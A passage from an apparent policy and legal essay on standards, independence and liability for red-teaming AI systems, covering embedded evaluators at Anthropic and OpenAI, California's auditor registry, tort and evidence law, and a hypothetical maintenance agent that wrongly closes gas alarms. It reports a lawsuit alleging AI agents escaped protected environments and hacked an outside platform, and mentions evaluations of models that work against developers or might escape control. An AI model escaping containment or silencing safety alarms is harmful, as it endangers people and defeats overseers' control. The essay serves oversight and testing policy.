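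SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe with known weapons was very small but not negligible, a judgement that a certified penetration tester could not have made.

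Testing for child safety also raises a legal problem, because the images a tester would try to produce are illegal to make. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised bodies test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material. Testers without such permission have to rely on indirect checks, and they should explain in their report what they could not try.

Testing the maintenance agent in the carbon monoxide case required a more ordinary specialist, such as a gas engineer, who would know that two warnings from the same flat ten minutes apart may not be duplicates. The testers would also have to run the whole agent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warned in October 2026 that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect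 of the software around it.

### Assessors inside the developer

Much AI red-teaming happens inside the developer's company, before outsiders can use the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers who see only the finished model arrive too late, because a model can do serious damage while the developer's staff are using it. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. The argument is sound, though Apollo is an outside tester and would gain from wider access.

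In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

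| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the internal risk team's, without customer data, privileged legal advice or, usually, model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them | The access and information it received |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
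| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

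METR's work at OpenAI will begin with misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a press report that Goodfire had turned down a sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that may later buy it.

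The assessors' funding varies too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Anthropic has discussed trials in which METR and other non-profits would use their own money. METR can probably afford this, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet, according to 春夏冬.

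In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take the reasoning behind METR's conclusions on trust.

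Critics consider these arrangements too weak. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes METR's independence. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

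*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an undated post, explains that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful accountability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it premature to talk of auditing while there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A developer that described one of METR's reviews to a jury as an audit would be overstating it. The reviews also concern catastrophic risks and models that work against their developers, so none of them would have led anyone to check a gas alarm.

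### California's registry of auditors

California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

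The law does not mention red-teaming. An outside firm would probably need to register if it checks whether a large developer follows the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. If the developer promised red-teaming in that framework, the audit could include checking that it was done. But a firm that only attacks a model and reports what happens is testing the model, and a voluntary test of the maintenance agent would probably fall outside the law.

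A claimant could read the definition more widely and argue that any test of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate concerns compliance with state law, because California's Civil Code requires everyone to use ordinary care. That reading would make almost every outside safety test a covered audit, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. But they did widen the definition. The 2025 draft covered only audits that a state statute required an independent third party to perform, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted definition has no such condition, so it can include an audit that a company chose to buy.

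Registered auditors must satisfy rules on all three qualities. The people on an audit must collectively have the necessary skills, including any specialised expertise, though the law sets no examination. An auditor may not assess its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee alone does not count as such an interest. Nobody may work on an audit if the client employed them in the previous 12 months in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals also may not seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months afterwards as well. Accountants can satisfy many of these rules by following their own profession's standards.

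The auditor must give the client a signed report that describes any gaps in the evidence or access, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The public does not automatically receive the report, but any individual can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, whereas CREST takes complaints only from clients and potential clients. If the test in the carbon monoxide case had been a covered audit, the guest could have complained to the agency, which could have investigated, removed the auditor from the registry and referred the matter to the attorney general. The law would not have given the guest any compensation.

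### Hard cases for independence

Suppose the maintenance agent's developer has an internal red team that can stop a release. Its members depend on the company for their salaries and perhaps hold its shares, so a favourable report from them deserves some suspicion. Their power is still valuable, because an outside firm can usually only warn the developer. The best evidence would be a record of the team's past decisions. If the team had blocked two releases in three years and management had accepted both decisions, a jury could reasonably conclude that the developer took testing seriously. A team that had never blocked a release might have found no reason to, or might have felt unable to.

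An outside firm can be less independent than that team. A testing firm that earns 80% of its revenue from one developer would probably close if it lost the contract. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards when a listed company or similar client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. AB 1405 sets no percentage, but the testing firm would struggle to show that its dependence on the developer did not impair its objectivity. Small specialist firms often start with one large client, so a strict limit could exclude some of the best testers. A standard could let them keep testing if they disclosed the client's share of their revenue and a second firm reviewed their work.

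Outsiders cannot confirm the conclusion of an assessor who cannot publish, though it may be honest. Transluce has a partial solution for results it may not publish. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. For a negligence claim, telling someone with the power to delay a release is more useful than publishing a report afterwards. The greater danger is that a developer will quote an assessor selectively. A developer that cites a favourable conclusion should have to let the assessor publicly correct the developer's account, and a standard could make this a condition of relying on the test.

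### The suits against Trustwave

The guest could also consider suing the testing firm. They have no contract, but under section 324A of the Second Restatement of Torts, a firm that undertakes work needed to protect other people can owe those people reasonable care. The guest would have to show that the firm's carelessness increased the danger, that the firm had taken over a duty the developer owed, or that someone's reliance on its work led to the injury. For example, the developer might have cancelled its own alarm tests because it trusted the firm's report. The claim would be much weaker if the firm merely missed a fault that nobody else would have looked for.

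Three lawsuits against the security company Trustwave show who tends to sue an assessor. In March 2014, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave over the theft of about 40 million card numbers from Target. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems and reported no vulnerabilities. Trustwave denied that Target had outsourced security to it, and the banks withdrew their claims within about a week.

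Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, sued Trustwave in 2015. It had hired Trustwave to investigate a theft of customers' card data, and Trustwave reported that the breach was contained. Affinity alleged that the investigation was inadequate and that another firm later found attackers still active in Affinity's network.

Two insurers, Lexington and Beazley, sued Trustwave in 2018 to recover $30 million they had paid to Heartland Payment Systems after a breach that exposed more than 100 million cards. They alleged that Trustwave had wrongly certified that Heartland complied with the payment-card industry's security standard. Trustwave replied that the claims came years too late. None of the three suits is known to have ended in a finding that Trustwave was careless, so they are poor evidence of how much care the law requires from an assessor.

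The claims by Affinity and the insurers arose from work for a paying client, and the contract for that work might have included a term limiting the assessor's liability. Such a term would not bind the guest, who never signed the contract. The guest also suffered a physical injury, while all the claimants against Trustwave had lost only money. An AI red-teamer should therefore expect more exposure to liability than a firm that checks card payments.

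### *Snyder* and the publisher of a standard

William Snyder contracted HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. Blood banks had no direct test for the virus yet, but they could have tested for signs of past hepatitis B infection, which were common among the donors most likely to carry HIV. Federal scientists had discussed this option with them in early 1983. The American Association of Blood Banks, a private body whose standards most of the industry followed, advised against using such tests routinely.

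In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict that found the association negligent and 30% responsible, which made its share $405,000 of the $1.35 million in damages. The association had never treated Snyder or handled his blood, but it inspected and accredited blood banks, and state regulators relied on its standards. The court reasoned that the association had sought this influence and invited hospitals and patients to rely on it. The association also had evidence of the danger when it gave its advice.

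Other courts have disagreed about when a standard-setter owes such a duty. In *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co.* (1999), an Illinois appellate court held that a trade institute owed no duty to carpenters hurt when roof trusses collapsed, because the institute did not control whether builders followed its recommendations. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appellate court held that a swimming-pool association did owe a duty in setting its standard for diving boards.

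CREST would have a good defence if someone sued it over the 2023 specification, because the document is voluntary and leaves the scope of a test to the buyer and provider. The specification's disclaimer would help against a member company or a client that had read it, but much less against an injured stranger. In *Snyder*, the court looked at what the association did and who it knew would rely on it.

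This may lead a cautious publisher to keep an AI standard vague. A standard that lists the harms to test, limits exclusions and comes with inspections would be far more useful to a court than CREST's current text, but it would also make its publisher look more like the blood banks' association. The publisher would do better to record the evidence behind each decision, give people outside the industry a vote, and revise the standard quickly after an accident. If the committee removed gas alarms from the list because developers complained about the cost, the minutes of that meeting would be hard to explain, even with a disclaimer.

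### Would liability improve testing?

Supporters of liability for assessors argue that it gives assessors a reason to be careful even when the client would accept less. Suppose carelessness leads a firm to miss a fault that causes a $5 million injury in one test out of 500. If the firm has to pay for those injuries, its expected liability is $10,000 per test. It will then do another $4,000 of work if that would halve the risk, since it saves $5,000. Without liability, its only financial reason to do the work would be its reputation.

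Their opponents worry that good assessors will leave. A one in 10,000 chance of having to pay for a $2 billion catastrophe would add $200,000 per test to the same firm's expected liability, more than three times its fee. No sensible firm would accept the work for that fee, and insurers might refuse to cover it. The problem is worse for non-profits that take no fee. The firms that remained might be those with too few assets to fear a lawsuit.

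In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make careless accountants liable to everyone who relied on a company's accounts. Judge Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the case concerned lost money, and the court kept accountants liable for fraud.

Both sides' concerns support limited liability. An assessor should be liable for work it agreed to do and did carelessly, up to an amount it can insure, and without limit if it knowingly signed a false statement. With a $5 million cap, the catastrophe in the example would add only $500 to the expected cost of a test, and the firm would still have reason to do the extra $4,000 of work. The cap should protect only the assessor. The developer chose to release the agent, so it should remain liable for the guest's full loss unless it can show that it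 took due care.

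## The test report as evidence for and against the developer

A developer that relies on its red-teaming in court must expect the other side to read the whole report. The guest's lawyers in the carbon monoxide case would probably demand it even if the developer never mentioned it. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), people suing OpenAI over ChatGPT will seek its red-teaming records and internal safety evaluations, but documented, repeated safety testing should also help a developer's defence.

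### Notice

Suppose testers give the maintenance agent 1,000 gas alarms in March, all during backlogs, and see it wrongly close 20 of them. The developer releases the agent unchanged in May, and the guest breathes the gas in November. To prove breach, the guest has to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of harm. The guest's lawyers can use the test report to show the jury that the developer knew the agent sometimes wrongly closed gas alarms. Without the report, they would need an expert to explain what the developer should have known.

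Lawyers call this knowledge notice. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, so the developer would have notice even if the engineer who received the report never told the chief executive. The finding also need not match the accident exactly. American courts usually ask whether an earlier incident was substantially similar, and they are less strict about this when the incident is used to prove notice rather than a defect. A finding that the agent had closed a smoke alarm would probably be similar enough, but a remark that it "sometimes sorts alerts wrongly" might not be.

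Knowing about a defect can also increase the damages. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could fail in a collision at about 20 miles per hour. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had cut from the jury's $125 million. The court reasoned that Ford's managers knew the test results, could have corrected the design cheaply, and chose not to. If Ford had made the tank safer, the same tests would have been good evidence of care.

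### From finding to repair

CREST's specification leaves repairs to the buyer. An AI standard should require the developer to complete a record for every serious finding. The table shows what the record might contain for the maintenance agent.

| Entry | What the developer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named person with the power to delay the release | The head of product |
| Deadline | A date for the repair, and what happens until then | 30 April; until then, the agent cannot close gas alarms |
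| Retest | Who checks the repair, on which version, and the result | The original testers try 1,000 new gas alarms on version 2.4 |
| Accepted risk | Any fault left in place, the reasons, who approved it and when the approval ends | The agent closes 1% of lift-fault alerts wrongly; engineers inspect the lifts daily; approval ends after six months |

The owner needs the power to delay the release, or the entry only identifies someone to blame. A missed deadline can also hurt the developer because a jury can easily understand it, which gives companies a reason to set late dates. For a fault that could kill someone, the standard should therefore require the dangerous function to stay off until it passes a retest.

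Leaving out the reasons for accepting a risk, as a cautious lawyer might advise, does not remove the finding from the test report, and the jury would have to guess why the company did nothing. Written reasons can also hurt the developer. If it had written that it would accept a few poisonings to avoid a three-week delay, the guest's lawyers would read that sentence to the jury repeatedly. The entry on lift faults would help the developer because it identifies another safeguard and shows that somebody considered whether it was enough. A developer that cannot write a similar explanation for gas alarms should repair the fault.

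### Causation

If the guest's complaint is about poor testing, proving causation means showing that a proper test would have found the fault, that the developer would have acted on the finding, and that its action would have prevented the poisoning. Even if each step is likely, all three together may not be. If each has a 75% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all three is only 42%.

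Suppose the developer tested gas alarms one at a time, although the standard also required tests during backlogs. The agent closes 2% of gas alarms during backlogs, so a compliant test with 1,000 such alarms would almost certainly have revealed the fault. Blocking the agent from closing gas alarms was simple, and a jury might think it 90% likely that the developer would have done so. An open alarm would probably have brought an engineer in time, say with 85% probability. The chance that proper testing would have prevented the injury is then about 76%, so the guest has proved causation.

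Now suppose the agent wrongly closes only one gas alarm in 200,000, with no pattern that anyone can find. The developer was just as careless to leave out the backlogs, but the compliant test would have had only about a 0.5% chance of producing a failure, so the guest would almost certainly have been poisoned anyway. To win, the guest would need to prove a different kind of carelessness, for example by showing that no reasonable developer would let an agent close gas alarms without a person checking.

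An expert could tell these cases apart by running the missing test on the version that caused the injury, but only if the developer kept that version with its settings and tools. A standard should therefore require developers to keep all three for as long as someone could sue.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI models are too opaque for claimants to connect missing tests with later injuries, and favours strict liability for that reason. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed an overdose of a drug. Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. In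 another case, a ship's captain did not go back to search for a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court ordered full damages although nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

A detailed standard would strengthen such an inference. If it required backlog tests because people can die when gas alarms are silenced, and the developer skipped them, the poisoning would be the kind of accident the requirement was meant to prevent. The developer could still respond with evidence that the fault was too rare for the tests to find.

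### What claimants have alleged about testing

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version to market. In another California suit over GPT-4o, First County Bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated".

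OpenAI disputes the Raines' account. In its answer to the complaint, it said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed. It also denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

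Proving that OpenAI cut the testing short will help the family more with breach than with causation, because they will still have to show what the red-teamers would have found with more time. To assess OpenAI's argument that the model passed, the jury would want to know what the tests covered. A test made up of single messages would be poor evidence about a conversation that lasted for months.

No judge appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI tested enough. A San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' suit with 11 others in February 2026 and paused them all until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families were still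 pursuing their claims on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case in a Florida federal court, Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleged that Character Technologies had released a dangerous chatbot app without adequate safety features, and that Google knew of the dangers from its own earlier work on similar technology. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided the developer, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. In these rulings, the judge considered only whether the allegations, if true,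 could support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the testing was adequate.

A newer suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026), challenges whether testing can make these systems safe at all. Four organisations ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's law on unfair business practices. They allege that the companies know of no reliable method to control their systems, and that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, which OpenAI did not discover for days. Because the claimants seek an injunction rather than damages for an injured person, they do not have to show that a particular test would have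 prevented a particular accident. A record of careful red-teaming would only partly answer their claims. The case is weeks old, and no ruling on its merits has emerged.

Developers have so far argued more often that they took reasonable care than that they could not have foreseen the harm. In response to complaints about a model's dangerous misaligned behaviour, they said that they had taken reasonable precautions, which makes their testing records central. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer responded to such a complaint by saying that nobody could have predicted the behaviour. Claims about a user's crimes have drawn a different defence. In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

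### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

A report helps the developer at trial only if the judge lets the jury hear about it. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinion. The party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the expert used reliable principles and methods;
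- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court explained how to judge the reliability of expert testimony. Judges may consider whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The factors are flexible, and a method need not satisfy all of them. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to check reliability to technical experts such as engineers, a group that would include red-teamers.

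Suppose the developer's expert wants to tell the jury that the agent wrongly closes fewer than 0.1% of gas alarms. The opinion is *testable* if another team can repeat the trials, which requires complete logs and a working copy of the agent. The *error rate* in *Daubert* is that of the testing method, which is different from the agent's failure rate. A judge would want to know, for instance, how often the automated scoring missed a wrongly closed alarm. *General acceptance* is a weak point because red-teamers have not agreed on what a good test includes.

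A published standard would help most with the factor of *controlling standards*, because the developer could show that its testers followed written rules rather than inventing a method that suited their client. But following rules does not prove that a test's results are accurate. Polygraph examiners also follow written procedures, and American courts still exclude most of their results. A standards body could strengthen the case for red-teaming by planting known faults in an agent, having several accredited firms test it, and publishing how many each firm found.

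The expert must also avoid claiming more than the data support. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Three thousand simulated alarms from one type of building could support an opinion about the agent's safety in similar buildings, but they would not support an opinion that it is safe in hospitals.

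Rule 702 applies to the guest's experts as well. The court might exclude an expert's testimony that better red-teaming would have found the fault if the expert had not run any tests or examined the logs. But the guest can use some parts of a report without expert opinion. A tester who says "I saw it close the alarm on 9 March" is describing an event, and a warning can put the developer on notice even if the method behind it would fail *Daubert*. This makes a recorded failure easier to use in court than a clean result.

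State courts have their own rules on expert evidence. The Raines' case is in California, where judges exclude speculative expert opinion under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) and still require general acceptance for new scientific techniques. If a judge treated red-teaming as such a technique, the lack of consensus could matter more than it would under *Daubert*.

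### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove its content is true. American courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine a document. The guest can usually avoid this problem. What the developer's employees wrote about their work is not hearsay under the rules because it counts as an opposing party's statement. If an outside firm wrote the report, the guest can avoid the hearsay rule by offering it only to prove that the developer was warned, whether or not the warning was correct.

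A developer offering the report in its own favour can use it to show what it believed when it released the agent, which is relevant to whether it acted reasonably. To prove that the agent had a low failure rate, the developer would need an exception to the hearsay rule, probably the one for records that a business makes routinely.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to apply an earlier version of that exception to a railway's report on a crossing accident, because the report was useful mainly for litigation, not for running trains. The guest's lawyers might cite the case against a test report labelled "defensible". The developer could reply that it tests every version to decide whether to release it, and that the testers wrote this report before anyone was hurt. Records showing that test results had delayed releases would support that reply. The developer could also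 call the testers as witnesses, so that the guest's lawyers could cross-examine them.

The published standard can also be hearsay if a party offers it to prove that the recommendations in it are right. Under an exception for learned treatises, an expert can rely on a publication that the court accepts as a reliable authority. The lawyers may then read passages to the jury but may not give the jury the document as an exhibit. If a standards body published the research behind its minimum hours and required tests, an expert could more easily establish that the standard is a reliable authority.

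### English courts

English judges have fewer reasons to exclude a red-team report. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they cannot exclude evidence in a civil case just because it is hearsay. When they decide how much weight to give it, they consider factors such as whether the party relying on it could reasonably have called its author as a witness. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed a claimant to rely on an official report on a fatal plane crash, including the investigators' opinions. A report from a firm that the developer paid would probably carry less weight than one from public investigators.

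A party needs the court's permission to call its own expert, and the judge can require both sides to share one. Experts owe their main duty to the court, whoever pays them. The firm that tested the agent would struggle to act as an independent expert on the quality of its own work, so its staff would more naturally testify about what they did and let someone else evaluate it.

### Privilege

A developer might hope to keep bad results secret by having its lawyers commission the tests. Lawyers already take part in some red-teaming. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which lawyers write prompts designed to produce legally risky answers and score each answer from 1 to 5. The lawyers then report the riskiest answers to the developers and the companies using the model so that they can reduce the risk.

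The two main protections in American law are attorney–client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Two data-breach disputes show how easily a technical report can fall outside both.

A hacker obtained the data of about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019. The bank already had a contract for the security company Mandiant to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work under the lawyers' direction. The bank gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the claimants, because the bank had not shown that it would have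 been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in 2021. Hackers had stolen information about a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui. Clark Hill said that one company had investigated the breach for ordinary business reasons and another for the firm's lawyers. The judge found little evidence that the first investigation had produced anything useful. The firm had shared the second company's report, which contained detailed advice on improving security, with its own IT staff and the FBI. The judge ordered the firm to disclose that report.

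A developer has an even weaker claim to keep a red-team report secret if it was written before release. Nobody has been hurt yet, the developer needs the results to decide whether to release the agent, and engineers use them to fix it. If a standard requires the test, the developer also cannot easily say that it ordered the test because of a lawsuit. English law would probably lead to the same result. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered disclosure of a report on a fatal railway accident because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose.

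Lawyers can still protect some work by keeping it separate from routine business work. In 2015, a federal court let Target withhold most documents from a lawyer-directed investigation into the theft of card data, because another team was investigating for business purposes. A developer could disclose its ordinary red-team report and keep a lawyer's memo about its likely liability confidential. The privilege would cover the memo but not the facts in it, so the guest's lawyers could still ask a tester whether the agent had closed an alarm.

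A developer with a valid claim to privilege may still be unable to use the favourable part of a report while withholding the rest. Suppose its testers found failures in March and none in April, after a partial repair. If the developer shows the jury the April results as proof of its care, the guest needs the March results to judge whether the repair was adequate. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that deliberately discloses privileged material may also have to disclose other material on the same subject if fairness requires considering them together. If a party introduces only part of a document, Rule 106 lets the other side have the rest introduced too.

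The choice affects other lawsuits too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The families' claims are also pending. Most American courts will not let a company share a privileged document with one opponent and withhold it from another, so a developer facing many suits has to decide early whether to use its testing in its defense. If it does, it can ask the judge to protect trade secrets by limiting who may read the logs.

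### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A test record may prove care, but it also gives claimants evidence of causation and notice, and notice brings the risk of punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same temptation to avoid knowing. Ramakrishnan is more worried about this temptation in AI because society depends on a few companies to discover dangers that outsiders do not yet understand.

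An invented example shows the incentive. An agent has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cause $10 million of harm. A test costing $150,000 would find the fault, and repairing it would cost $1 million. If the developer never tests, victims can prove their case only 20% of the time. If the developer finds the fault and ignores it, victims win 90% of the time and punitive damages double the award. In the last column, the law requires the test, and skipping it raises the victims' chance of winning to 60%.

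| Developer's choice | Expected cost without a required test | Expected cost with a required test |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Test, and repair any fault | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Test, and ignore any fault | $1,950,000 | $1,950,000 |

Without the requirement, the developer saves $50,000 by not testing, although testing and repair would prevent $1 million of expected harm. The requirement makes testing and repair the developer's cheapest choice. A voluntary standard would have this effect only if juries held a developer's refusal to use it against the developer, and they might not if few companies had adopted it.

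The law already limits how much a manufacturer can gain by not knowing its product's dangers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court ruled that asbestos manufacturers had a duty to test their products and would be judged as if they knew what an expert would know about the dangers. But a claimant still has to show what the missing test would have found, which may be impossible if nobody has studied the danger.

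A required standard works well for dangers that the people who write it know about, such as silenced gas alarms, because they can specify how to test for them. It cannot specify tests for a danger that nobody has thought of. A developer might complete every required test and then stop, because further research could only add to the evidence against it. It might also pick testers who are unlikely to find much. Minimum hours and accreditation would make this harder, but they would not give the developer a reason to look for dangers the required tests don't cover.

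The standard would not solve the disclosure problem either, because a developer could test properly and still keep the results private until someone sued. Public statements can quickly become evidence. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, for example, quotes Anthropic's securities filing on how large the harm from an AI catastrophe could be. Ramakrishnan points out that developers can also avoid creating records. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download does not collect the usage logs that could connect the model to a cyberattack.

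Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages against a developer that fails to discover and disclose harm it has caused, or fails to hire credible independent investigators. He doubts any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and give outsiders the power to check their work. That would cover more than a testing standard can, because an outside investigator could follow up a strange result that wasn't on any list.

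Legislators could also keep some findings out of court. In American damages suits over plane crashes, for example, courts can admit factual reports by the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators but not the Board's conclusions about the cause. A similar rule for red-teaming might let testers write more frankly, but it would hide their most serious warnings from the jury in a case like the guest's. A narrower rule could protect only opinions about faults that the developer repaired and successfully retested before anyone was hurt. The guest would lose little under that rule, because the warning about the gas alarms would remain admissible while the fault was unrepaired.

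## What regulators have required of testing standards

CREST cannot force anyone to use its specification, but a regulator can require a test and demand to see the results. British authorities have built two penetration-testing schemes on this basis, CBEST for finance and CHECK for government, and the European Union now requires large financial firms to undergo similar tests. The table compares the three schemes.

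| | CBEST | CHECK | EU threat-led testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The regulator picks the services, then agrees the details with the firm | The customer and the testing company | The firm, if the authority approves |
| Who qualifies the testers | The Bank of England, which also requires CREST membership | The NCSC, using a professional body's titles | The firm checks them against legal criteria, and the authority can block them |
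| Who sees the results | The firm and the regulator | The customer, and the NCSC on request | The firm and the authority |
| If the testers find serious faults | The regulator supervises the repairs | The customer decides what to do | The firm sends the authority a repair plan |
| If the test breaks the rules | It does not count as a CBEST | The testing company puts its membership at risk | The firm may get no attestation |

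### CBEST

British financial regulators have used CBEST since 2014 to test how well important firms withstand a realistic cyberattack. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives the average length of a test as 9 to 12 months.

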